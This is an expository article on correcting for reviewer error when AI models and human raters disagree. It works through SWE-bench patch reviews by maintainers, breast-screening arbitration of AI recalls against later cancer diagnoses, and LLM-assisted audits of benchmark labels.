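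The same arithmetic applies to two independent panels, such as the chest-radiograph panels that often settled on different answers. If two panels disagree on 20% of the disputes, their average error rate across all the disputes is at least 10%. But their agreement on the other 80% doesn't show that they were right. Suppose each panel has an *a* of 0.6. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 52% of the disputes in which the model is right (0.6² + 0.4²). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on all of those disputes, even though neither panel is any more accurate.

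Researchers can use later evidence that reveals these shared mistakes, such as a cancer diagnosis, to measure *a* and *b* directly on the disputed cases, so they don't need controls of similar difficulty.

Researchers can't safely use a reviewer's error rates on one model's answers to correct another model's scores. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an AI judge, Gemma 4 31B, mark two other models' answers to biology questions with known answers. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability *a* and rejects a wrong one with probability *b*. Youden's J, which is *a* + *b* − 1, was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 11.5 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same *a* and *b* put it 21.8 points behind. A reviewer's error rates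 can also vary between kinds of item. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a version of its correction that allows for this by dividing the items into groups.

If the truth is available for a random sample of the disputes, researchers can estimate *q* from that sample and use the reviewer's other verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. PPI++ works this way, and gives the verdicts less weight the worse the reviewer is. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated the lead, estimating it at nearly 14 points.

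### Code that maintainers had already accepted

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system writes a patch for each problem, and the patch counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked whether the people who maintain those projects would accept patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR told them that some patches came from humans, but not which ones.

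A maintainer may also reject a good patch, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%.

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with an *a* of 0.68 and a *b* of 1, where *a* is the chance that a maintainer accepts a good patch and *b* is the chance that a maintainer rejects a bad one. METR measured *a* but assumed *b*. If maintainers accept one in ten bad patches, *b* is 0.9, and a 34% acceptance rate implies that 41% of the reviewed patches are good, rather than 50%. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and the maintainers found a valid fix for only 1 of the 27 problems. That suggests *b* is high, but METR didn't choose those patches at random, and bad patches that pass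 the tests are probably harder to recognize.

The 68% is also an imperfect measure of *a*. It is the rate at which today's maintainers agreed with an earlier decision to accept a patch, and some of those decisions may have been wrong. If 16% of the 47 patches should not have been accepted, and the maintainers were right to reject all of those, *a* is about 81%. But METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognized patches that were already part of their project. If that made them more lenient, 68% is too high to apply to AI-written patches.

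METR's main finding doesn't depend on the 68% being exact. On average, the tests' pass rate was 34.9 points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that, before the correction, the tests passed about 58% of patches on average and the maintainers accepted about 23%. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches and has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. Across that range, the corrected gap would be between about 15 and 29 points, and a *b* below 1 would make it wider. Maintainers would have to reject about 61% of good patches for the gap to disappear.

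### How uncertainty about the reviewer widens the interval

Researchers who correct for the reviewer's errors also need to allow for how precisely they have measured them. The approximate standard error of *q* is:

√[ p(1 − p)/n + q²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − q)²b(1 − b)/m₂ ] / (a + b − 1)

Here *n* is the number of disputes, *m₁* is the number of controls on which the model was right and *m₂* is the number on which the human was right. For the reviewer with an *a* of 0.6 and a *b* of 0.9, who gave the model 80 of 200 disputes, the results are:

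| What the researchers know about the reviewer | Estimate of *q* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so they assume the reviewer is perfect | 40% | 33% to 47% |
| *a* and *b* exactly | 60% | 46% to 74% |
| *a* and *b* from 200 controls of each kind | 60% | 44% to 76% |
| *a* and *b* from 50 controls of each kind | 60% | 38% to 82% |

The narrowest interval is the only one that doesn't contain the true value. With 50 controls of each kind, the model's lead in accuracy over all 1,000 replies could be anywhere from −5 to 13 points. Even if we knew *a* and *b* exactly, we couldn't conclude that the model was right more often, because dividing by *a* + *b* − 1, here 0.5, doubles the random error from the verdicts. With this reviewer, it would take about 370 disputes to rule out a tie between the model and the human raters, compared with about 93 with a perfect reviewer.

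Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend running a small pilot to find which error rate contributes more uncertainty, then collecting more of the controls that measure it. In this example, uncertainty about *a* contributes six times as much to the variance as uncertainty about *b*, so about 70 of 100 controls should be items on which the model was right. Lee and colleagues treat human judgments as the truth when they measure an AI judge's errors. That isn't possible when the dispute is over whether the human was right, so the answers to the controls have to come from a better source than the human raters.

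In the HIV example, the corrected estimate of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that error comes from the study that measured the test's accuracy, which included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.7%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize the correction for treating a test's accuracy as certain. That is a fair criticism of how people often use the correction, but the 1978 paper included a formula that allows for this uncertainty, as Edwards and colleagues point out.

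Simulation can also produce an interval for the corrected result. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers randomly varied these two rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

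Izbicki and colleagues also note that the correction often gives negative estimates. A reviewer with an *a* of 0.95 and a *b* of 0.6 would decide for the model about 40% of the time even if the model were never right. If the model wins only 35% of the verdicts, the formula gives a *q* of −9%. That can happen by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it suggests that the controls don't resemble the disputes.

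### When the model is better than every reviewer

Suppose the model is right about some disputes because it notices something that no available reviewer can recognize. Reviewers who trust their own reading will side with the human, so *a* falls on exactly these items. Reviewers who defer to the model will raise *a*, but they will also accept its mistakes, so *b* falls. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research reporting that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. Either way, *a* + *b* is close to 1 on these items, so the verdicts provide almost no evidence about who was right.

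Controls can make this worse. Suppose 100 of the 200 disputes are ordinary and 100 are beyond the reviewer, who trusts their own reading.

| | Ordinary disputes | Disputes beyond the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *b* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Verdicts the model wins | 42 | 10 |

The model wins 52 of the 200 verdicts (26%), although it was right in 120 of the disputes (60%). The researchers try to correct for this, but they only have controls for the ordinary kind of dispute, because nobody knows the answers to the other kind. These controls give 0.9 for both *a* and *b*, so the formula lowers the estimate from 26% to 20%, further from the truth. The correct average for *a* across all 200 disputes is 0.37, which would give an estimate of 60%, but the researchers cannot measure it.

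A reviewer can sometimes check an answer that they could never have found. Few people would have noticed what was wrong with the three mislabelled patches, but anyone who can run the program can try the input that breaks each one. A model that supplies such an input raises *a* because the reviewer can see that the model is right without having to trust it.

Where no such check exists, researchers need true labels from another source, such as later outcomes, and a reviewer's verdicts can replace only some of them. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. If measuring the model's accuracy would take 1,000 true labels without the judge, it would still take at least 500 using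 the judge.

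## How reviewers overruled correct model calls in breast screening

In breast screening, researchers can check reviewers' decisions against later diagnoses. If a reviewer dismisses a model's warning and the woman is diagnosed with breast cancer a year later, the dismissal may have been a mistake. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens, using the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centers, with 39 months of follow-up after each mammogram.

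Britain's National Health Service invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two people read it, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some cases go to a further review, called arbitration, for the final decision. Warren and colleagues reran this process in two versions on old mammograms, mostly from 2016. The human arm used the original two readers' decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader with an AI system developed by Google. Both arms included all 45,602 women who remained after exclusions, most of which were for images that the AI isn't designed to read.

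Center 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while center 2 arbitrated every case in which at least one reader wanted to recall the woman. Of the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration, 3,449 were in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Twenty-two accredited readers, with an average of 13.5 years of experience, worked in pairs to review them.

Each pair of reviewers could discuss the case. They first looked at the current mammogram, often alongside one from the previous screening round, which the AI does not analyze. They then saw the first reader's opinion and either the second reader's opinion or the boxes the AI drew around suspicious areas. They knew when they were reviewing an AI's decision, but the AI gave no reasons or confidence scores.

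Within the 39 months, 723 women had a cancer diagnosis. The original screening found 352 of these cancers ("screen-detected"). Another 136 were interval cancers, which were diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening. The remaining 235 were next-round cancers, found at the next screening about three years later.

### What arbitration removed

The table shows the share of cancers each arm detected. Before arbitration, a woman counts as recalled if either rater recommended recalling her.

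| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity (44,879 women without cancer) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

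Before arbitration, the AI arm had caught 473 cancers and the human arm 403. After arbitration, the figures were 356 and 347, so the AI arm's lead fell from 70 to 9. Its entire early lead came from interval and next-round cancers, which the original screening had missed. The AI arm flagged 124 of these, of which 31 remained after arbitration, while the human arm flagged 51, of which 21 remained.

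In return, arbitration spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall in the AI arm, and about 2,300 in the human arm. The study mainly tested whether the AI arm was "noninferior", meaning no more than 5 percentage points worse in either sensitivity or specificity. It met that standard easily, with sensitivity 1.2 points higher than the human arm's (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2) and specificity 0.3 points higher. The AI arm also needed about half as many initial human readings, although the number of arbitrations rose by 142% at center 1 and 22% at center 2.

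A companion paper shows that leaving out the reviewers would have overstated the AI's benefit. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same system alone on 115,973 women from five NHS services, including the two in the arbitration study. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. They also simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, which increased arbitration readings by 60% and cancer detection by 18% to 20%. In the study with real reviewers, the AI arm detected 17% more cancers than the human arm before arbitration, but only 3% more afterwards.

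### How often the reviewers rejected the AI's correct calls

The reviewers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer: 13 with screen-detected cancers, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. Warren and colleagues compare the 93 with the 8,732 arbitrations, a rate of about 1%. This rate makes such mistakes look rare because the total includes the human arm, where there was no AI decision to overrule, and because most of the women had no cancer. The share of the AI's correct recalls that the reviewers rejected is more informative, and we can estimate it from the paper's percentages.

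| | Women the AI wanted to recall | Reviewers overruled the AI | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancer | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval or next-round cancer | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer during follow-up | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The first column includes women whom the first reader also wanted to recall, and center 1 recalled some of them without a review. The shares would be somewhat higher among only the cases that the pairs reviewed.

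The reviewers rarely rejected the AI's recalls when the original screening had also found the cancer. When it hadn't, they rejected the AI's recalls about as often for women who went on to have a cancer diagnosis as for women who didn't. In the reviewer-error formula, *a* would be about 0.24 and *b* about 0.74 for these women. These add up to almost 1, so the verdicts carried almost no information about which recalls were right.

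Leaving aside screen-detected cancers, the reviewers overruled the AI on 2,387 women, and 97% of those women had no cancer during follow-up. The reviewers would have been right just as often if they had rejected recalls from this group at random, because few of the women had cancer.

Reviewers in both arms could not distinguish the cancers that the original screening had missed from false alarms, so distrust of AI alone does not explain why they overruled correct calls. In the human arm, they kept 41% of the recalls for interval and next-round cancers and 40% of the false recalls. In the AI arm, they kept 25% and 27%. They may have been stricter there because they knew the second opinion came from AI, or because the findings it flagged were harder to confirm.

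The AI's warnings contained information that the reviewers discarded. About 3.4% of the 2,387 women had an interval or next-round cancer, compared with roughly 0.6% of the women whom neither the AI nor the first reader wanted to recall. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports a similar pattern without AI. Women whose mammograms had been discussed and dismissed at a consensus meeting had higher odds of later cancer than women whom both readers had passed. A dismissed warning may therefore still be a reason to screen a woman again sooner.

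### Right about the woman, wrong about the location

For 84 of the 93 women, experts who took no part in the arbitration could mark where the cancer was or where it later appeared.

| Where the AI drew its boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer and nowhere else | 24 |
| On the cancer and also elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only in the wrong place | 36 |

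The AI correctly predicted that those 36 women had cancer or soon would, but it was wrong if its output is taken as a claim that a particular spot looks like cancer. The reviewers were looking at the spot, and if they judged the marked area to be harmless, they may well have been right.

A recall might still have led doctors to the cancer, since they could have examined the rest of the breast. But if the AI had marked a harmless cluster of calcium in the left breast, a biopsy there would not have revealed a tumor in the right one. Counting such a recall as a detected cancer assumes the doctors would have found the tumor anyway.

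Some of these recalls were probably luck. The AI wanted to recall about 7% of the women who had no cancer. If its warnings had been unrelated to interval and next-round cancers, it would still have flagged about 26 of the 371 women who had one of these cancers. It flagged about 105, so luck can't explain most of them. In the five-service study, the AI marked the correct breast in 88% of the interval cancers it flagged but the cancer itself in only 58%. For next-round cancers, the figures were 86% and 53%. So many of the misplaced boxes were still in the correct breast, but that isn't much help to a reviewer examining one small area.

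Xi and Golden (2026) are less careful about the distinction in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, a post on Google's research site. They write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI's correct decisions on all 93 cancers. Excluding the 36 with wrong locations, at most 57 can have been mistakes about an area that the AI had marked.

Google had a stake in the result. It built the system, employs several of the paper's authors and, as the vendor, provided the reviewers' training in how to interpret the AI. The news article *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that Google has a 20-year agreement with the company iCAD to sell its mammography AI as an independent second reader. But a British public body, the National Institute for Health and Care Research, funded the study. The paper also reports the wrong locations, and its main comparison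 shows no clear advantage for the AI arm in cancer detection.

Misplaced boxes may also have made reviewers less likely to trust correct ones. The overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes per woman, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. A reviewer who has just dismissed two boxes around harmless tissue may pay too little attention to a third around a faint tumor.

### What the reviewers could have seen

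Even a correctly placed box doesn't prove the reviewers were careless. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* notes that some cancers develop after screening and leave no signs on the earlier mammogram. Others may be present but too faint for a person to recognize.

Researchers investigate this by showing radiologists the old mammogram together with the later one on which the cancer is clear. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, did so for 120 interval cancers in Norway to which another AI system had given its highest risk score. The AI had marked the correct location in 93 of them. Four radiologists, who knew where each cancer had appeared, classified what they could see on the old mammogram:

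| Finding at the location the AI had correctly marked | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Obvious abnormality | 13 |
| Subtle sign that might not justify a recall | 12 |
| Non-specific sign, with a recall unlikely | 31 |
| Nothing the radiologists considered abnormal | 37 |

Only 25 of the 93 had a sign that might have led to a recall, and even the 12 subtle ones would not necessarily have done so. The AI had also marked 67 of the 93 in only one of the two standard views of the breast, which makes a mark less convincing.

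Other reviews also found that many interval cancers were invisible on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists found no abnormality in 82 of 119 cases (69%) from a Swiss screening program. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports the same for 41% of 46 cases screened with a three-dimensional form of mammography.

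In the London study, the AI had correctly located at least 35 of the 80 interval and next-round cancers on which the reviewers overruled it. If the Norwegian proportion applied there, 10 to 15 would have had signs that a careful radiologist might have acted on. This is a rough guess, since the AI systems, countries and screening intervals differ.

These hindsight reviews can show whether a reviewer missed something that other radiologists would have seen. But radiologists may not recognize the pattern the AI used, even when they know the later diagnosis, so a review that finds nothing doesn't prove that the AI's call had no basis in the image. In 24 of the 93 Norwegian cases, the radiologists saw no feature where the AI had correctly drawn its box.

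A reviewer also has to decide whether a suspicion is strong enough to justify a recall, which means more tests and worry for the woman. If the two centers had accepted all 2,400 AI recalls that the reviewers rejected, they would have recalled 93 women with cancer, or about 1 in 26. The AI had definitely marked the right place in only 48 of those women, or 1 in 50 of the rejected recalls. Among the women who were recalled in the AI arm, 1 in 5 had cancer. Reviewers who couldn't tell the 93 from the other 2,307 had good reason to reject them all, even though some of the calls were correct.

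Comparing mammograms with earlier ones may also have led reviewers to overrule correct calls. An earlier mammogram was available for 75% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with 51% of all the cases reviewed in the AI arm. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, so the comparison helps reviewers reject false alarms, but it can also lead them to dismiss a slow-growing cancer.

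Calcium deposits, or calcifications, pose a similar problem. After the study, 12 of 21 reviewers said that the AI was unreliable because it flagged too many of them. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of high-scoring mammograms, partly supports their complaint. Calcifications alone made up about 70% of the marks from two AI models in negative cases, but only 25% in cancer cases. Yet calcifications can be the first visible sign of a tumor. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) looked back at cancers that AI models had scored as high-risk at two earlier screenings. Twelve of these cancers appeared at diagnosis as a dense area with calcifications, and in seven of the twelve the radiologists could see calcifications alone on the images from two years earlier.

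### How the reference standard treats humans and AI

The later diagnoses are better evidence than the reviewers' opinions, but they don't give a fair comparison between the original readers and the AI. A cancer counts as screen-detected only if the original screening found it, so at least one of the two human readers must have flagged it. The human arm's sensitivity for these cancers before arbitration is therefore 100% by definition. The AI arm keeps only the first of those readers, so it could at best match that figure, and it missed three of the cancers.

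If the AI spotted a cancer that both original readers had missed, its recall counts as a false alarm unless someone else diagnosed the cancer within 39 months. This could especially affect slow-growing cancers, because people reading without the AI may have missed them again at the next screening. Martiniussen and colleagues studied 281 cancers, and each of two AI models had given more than 40 of them a high score at both earlier screenings. Four years before diagnosis, the models had marked the correct location in 61% and 57% of those high-scoring cases. A similar case in London could have been diagnosed after the 39 months, so some of the 2,307 "correct" rejections may have been mistakes too.

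Other errors in the reference standard favor the AI. If the AI marked harmless tissue in a woman who developed cancer a year later, the decision to recall her counts as correct. Nobody has measured how far these errors offset the ones that count against the AI.

The screen-detected cancers also provide a check on the reviewers that doesn't involve the AI. In the human arm, the new pairs saw the same two readers' opinions that the original panel had seen, but they dismissed 26 (7%) of the 352 cancers that the original screening had caught. Their miss rate among the cancers they reviewed must be higher, because center 1 didn't send them the women whom both readers had wanted to recall.

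Follow-up also reveals shared errors. For 250 of the 723 women with cancer, neither the AI nor the first reader recommended recall, so neither center's rules would have sent them to a reviewer. However, some of those cancers probably didn't exist yet.

### Dismissed calls that still await follow-up

Most studies of reviewers can't run for several years to get an answer. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study that used a different AI system, Mia, in live screening in the Aberdeen area in 2023. Two people read the mammograms of all 10,889 women in the analysis, as usual, with a third reader for disagreements, and none of these readers saw the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers looked at her mammogram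 again with the AI's marks.

The AI sent 1,345 women to this extra review. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. In 4 of those 11 cases, an arbitration panel in the routine process had already decided against a recall. The AI's marks may have led the second panel to reverse those decisions, but that panel also had instructions to recall women with subtle changes.

The other 1,290 women received no further tests. The reviewers' most common reasons were that the area hadn't changed noticeably since the last mammogram (54%) and that it looked benign (30%). They made 63% of all their decisions within 30 seconds. That may be long enough to recognize a harmless calcium deposit, but decision times don't show how many of the dismissed women had cancer.

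De Vries and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that three-year follow-up was not yet available, and that the screening center would monitor interval cancers through its standard audit. The last women in the study reached the three-year mark in October 2026. The 11 cancers show that the AI was right about some women whom routine screening had cleared. But the study can't yet show how often the senior readers were right to overrule the AI, or how sensitive the AI and the human readers were.

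If 3.4% of the dismissed women in Aberdeen turn out to have an interval or next-round cancer, as in London, that would be about 43 women, four times as many as the extra review found. This is a rough estimate, and the true number is probably lower. Mia recommended recall for nearly twice the share of women that Google's system did, so more of its recommendations were probably false alarms.

To learn whether radiologists were right to overrule the AI, researchers have to follow up the women whose AI flags were overruled. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 105,934 women, in which there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the standard double-reading group. This is good evidence that the AI-supported process as a whole was no worse. It can't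 show whether a radiologist who overruled the AI was right, because the totals combine cancers that the AI had flagged with those that everyone had missed.

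## Audits of human labels in text datasets and benchmarks

A wrong label on a summary or a chatbot's reply usually stays wrong until somebody rereads the item, whereas a wrong decision about a mammogram may come to light when the woman develops symptoms. Rereading a whole dataset is expensive, so researchers use models to pick out the items that look mislabelled and have people check only those.

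### Relabelling 640 items

Nahum and colleagues corrected the label on the Hillary Clinton reply during a review of four datasets from the TRUE benchmark. Each item pairs a source text with a second text, and the label records whether the second is factually consistent with the first. The second texts are news summaries in MNBM, dialogue replies in BEGIN, claims based on Wikipedia edits in VitaminC and reworded sentences in PAWS. They took 160 items from each dataset.

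An ensemble of GPT-4 and PaLM2 labelled all 640 items. Its confidence was the averaged probability of the label it chose. Two of the paper's authors then judged each disputed item independently, without seeing either label, and discussed the items on which they differed. No expert checked the labels that the ensemble agreed with.

The reviewers agreed on 75.7% of the 222 items before the discussion (kappa 0.486) and on 93.2% afterwards (kappa 0.851). The number of items they disagreed on fell from about 54 to about 15. Of the verdicts that changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent"; in these cases, one reviewer had found an inconsistency that the other had missed.

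A single added word is easy to miss. One source sentence in PAWS says that David was born "with his twin Charles", and the reworded version says "with his twin father Charles". The dataset labels the two as consistent. The ensemble gave that label a 4% probability of being correct, and the reviewers agreed with the ensemble. The error is hard to dispute once someone points out the extra word, as with the broken ribs in the chest-radiograph study.

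The blinding was imperfect because the reviewers saw no control items and knew that every item was disputed. In MNBM, they might even have guessed which side gave which label. Only about 17 of its 160 labels were "consistent", so the ensemble must have called the summary consistent in at least 46 of the 63 disputes. If the reviewers did guess, they don't seem to have favored their own method, since they decided most of the MNBM disputes against it.

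### Faulty labels that were still more accurate than the model

The paper reports how often the ensemble disagreed with each dataset and how often the reviewers found the dataset's label wrong. Because there are only two labels, the dataset's label was right in the remaining disputes, so these two rates give the gap in accuracy. In the table, the percentages for the four datasets come from the paper, and the other figures are calculated.

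| Dataset | Items in dispute | Wrong labels found | Disputes the ensemble won | Disputes the label won | Ensemble's lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 34 | 21 | +8.1 points |
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 27 | 36 | −5.6 points |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 13 | 15 | −1.3 points |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 10 | 26 | −10.0 points |
| All four | 28.4% | 13.1% | 84 | 98 | −2.2 points |

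The labels contained many errors, but on three of the four datasets they were more accurate than the ensemble used to find those errors. Only the gap on PAWS is statistically significant (p = 0.01 by McNemar's test). The p-value is about 0.1 for BEGIN and about 0.3 for all four datasets together. The table lists 182 disputes, 40 fewer than the 222 items in the agreement figures, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

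TRUE's merging of BEGIN's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels may account for some of that dataset's errors, so they weren't necessarily the annotators' fault.

The answer to the question in the paper's title is that language models are better than reported. The ensemble matched 71.6% of the original labels and 84.7% of the corrected ones. But settling each of the 182 disputes by coin toss would have raised the expected figure to 85.8%, so the increase alone is no evidence that the ensemble was good at finding errors. The original labels matched 86.9% of the corrected ones. Nahum and colleagues made the same comparison using the weighted F1 score, a related measure, and got 0.83 for the ensemble and 0.87 for the original labels.

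All these figures assume that the 458 unreviewed labels are correct. If GPT-4 had seen a dataset's labels during training, it might have repeated some of the wrong ones. Nahum and colleagues point out that this would make their method find fewer errors. It would also make the ensemble look more accurate than it is, because every repeated error counts as a correct answer.

Nahum and colleagues had some evidence of where the original labels and the ensemble might share errors. They had paid crowd workers to label 400 of the items, with three workers on each. On about 55 of these, all three workers chose "consistent", while the original and final labels were both "inconsistent". Nahum and colleagues attribute this to the workers' inattention, which is probably right for most of the 55, since the workers' kappa with one another was only 0.07. But where the ensemble had also labeled an item "inconsistent",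 no expert checked whether the workers were right.

### Confident disagreements

The ensemble's confidence was a good predictor of whether the reviewers would side with it over the original label. When its confidence was above 95%, the reviewers found the original label wrong more than two thirds of the time.

Nahum and colleagues split the 182 disputes into five groups of similar size, and the two in which the ensemble was most confident make up this range. Those two groups would contain about 73 disputes, of which the ensemble won at least 49. It therefore won no more than 35 of the other 109, or about a third, so an ensemble that is only 60% sure that a label is wrong is usually mistaken.

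This suggests that the model would be better used to correct some of the annotators' labels than to replace the annotators. On these rough numbers, using the ensemble's labels in the 73 disputes where it was most confident, and the original labels everywhere else, would correct 49 labels and make 24 correct labels wrong. Accuracy would rise from 87% to about 91%, above that of the annotators or the ensemble alone.

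The researchers tried something similar on the datasets' remaining items, which they used to train a smaller model. They removed or reversed the labels that the ensemble confidently rejected. Both changes improved the model by up to 4% when the confidence threshold was high. Removing or reversing the same number of labels at random did not help. At high confidence, reversing worked better than removing, perhaps because it left more data to train on.

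### Why re-scoring favors models that resemble the ensemble

Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models against both the original and the corrected labels of the 640 items.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (in the ensemble) | 73% | 83% | +10 points |
| PaLM2 (in the ensemble) | 71% | 81% | +10 points |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% | +9 points |
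| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 79% | +9 points |
| Mistral v0.3 | 62% | 68% | +6 points |
| Mistral v0.2 | 66% | 72% | +6 points |
| Llama 3 | 52% | 55% | +3 points |
| DeBERTa, with extra training on related datasets | 87% | 87% | 0 points |
| DeBERTa | 76% | 73% | −3 points |

Scores rose most for the two models used to select items for review. Each of the 84 corrections replaced the original label with the ensemble's prediction. A correction raises a model's score if the model predicted the new label and lowers it if the model predicted the old one. GPT-4's gain of 10 points implies that its predictions matched about 74 of the 84 new labels, while DeBERTa's matched only about 32.

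The corrections are presumably mostly right, so it was fair for them to raise GPT-4's score. The unfairness comes from the errors that the review could not find. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot replies, the model and the human make the same 40 errors, and the model's true accuracy is 88%. A perfect review of the disagreements leaves those 40 wrong labels in place, and the model scores 92% because its answers match them.

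A second model might also be 88% accurate but make different mistakes, getting 30 of those 40 replies right. Against the same corrected labels, those 30 answers would count as wrong and the other 10 as right, so it would score 86%. The two models would score 6 points apart despite being equally accurate, because the first model's answers determined which labels were reviewed.

Nahum and colleagues offer another explanation for DeBERTa's poor performance. They trained it on the datasets' original labels, so it may have learned the annotators' errors. On the items with corrected labels, the right answer was "consistent" 58% of the time, but DeBERTa gave that answer only 36% of the time, close to its rate on the other items. This explanation is plausible, and the selection of items could also contribute to the gap. Having experts review a random sample of the 458 agreed items would show how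 much the selection contributes.

The choice of measure also affects the ranking. The paper ranks the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a consistent item higher than an inconsistent one. When the labels are corrected, GPT-4 rises from third place to first on this measure, and DeBERTa falls from second to eighth. But the version of DeBERTa with extra training has the highest accuracy on both sets of labels, 4 points ahead of GPT-4 on the corrected ones. The paper's claim that models may perform "up to 15% better" refers to a relative increase in ROC AUC, from 0.81 to 0.93.

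### Which humans the model beat

The ensemble outperformed the crowd workers, whom the researchers had recruited with only minimal qualifications. Against the corrected labels, the ensemble had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.53 for the workers' majority vote. The researchers had already rejected about half of the submitted work, often because a worker had copied the same explanation from item to item. On most of these datasets, the ensemble did not outperform the original annotators, who in MNBM and BEGIN had trained in two pilot studies.

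SummEval, the benchmark of summaries graded from 1 to 5, allows a fairer test because the model had no influence on which items the experts saw. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated all 1,600 summaries. Nahum and colleagues checked the crowd workers' median rating against the experts' median, which they treated as the truth. They built a new ensemble from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and looked at the ratings on which it differed from the crowd workers by more than one point. At every level of confidence, the ensemble was closer to the experts more often than the crowd workers were.

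Averaged over the four qualities graded, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.57 for the ensemble and 0.04 for the crowd workers. The workers agreed with one another almost as well as the experts did (alpha of 0.50 versus 0.58), so the two groups would have seemed about equally good if judged only by their internal agreement.

### Two AI judges against three benchmarks

*JEV-as-a-Judge*, which compares a low-cost judging model with GPT-6, also reviews disputed benchmark labels. It covers 990 items from three benchmarks. In RewardBench and JudgeBench, the judge picks the better of two answers. JudgeBench concentrates on questions with objectively correct answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether the evidence supplied with an answer supports it.

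The researchers took all 163 items on which JEV or GPT-6 contradicted the benchmark's label and added 20 controls on which both had matched the label. A member of the research team judged the 183 items without seeing the labels, the models' answers or which items were controls. The reviewer could use reference works, calculators and code, but no AI assistant. For pairs of answers, the options included "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" and "cannot determine", which the researchers later combined into one undecided category.

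The protocol called for a second person to judge every item, but the researchers used a model, Claude Fable 5.1, instead and recorded the departure. Where Claude agreed with the human reviewer, the human's verdict stood. One of the paper's authors, who had already seen the overall results but not the answers to individual items, decided the 39 items on which they differed.

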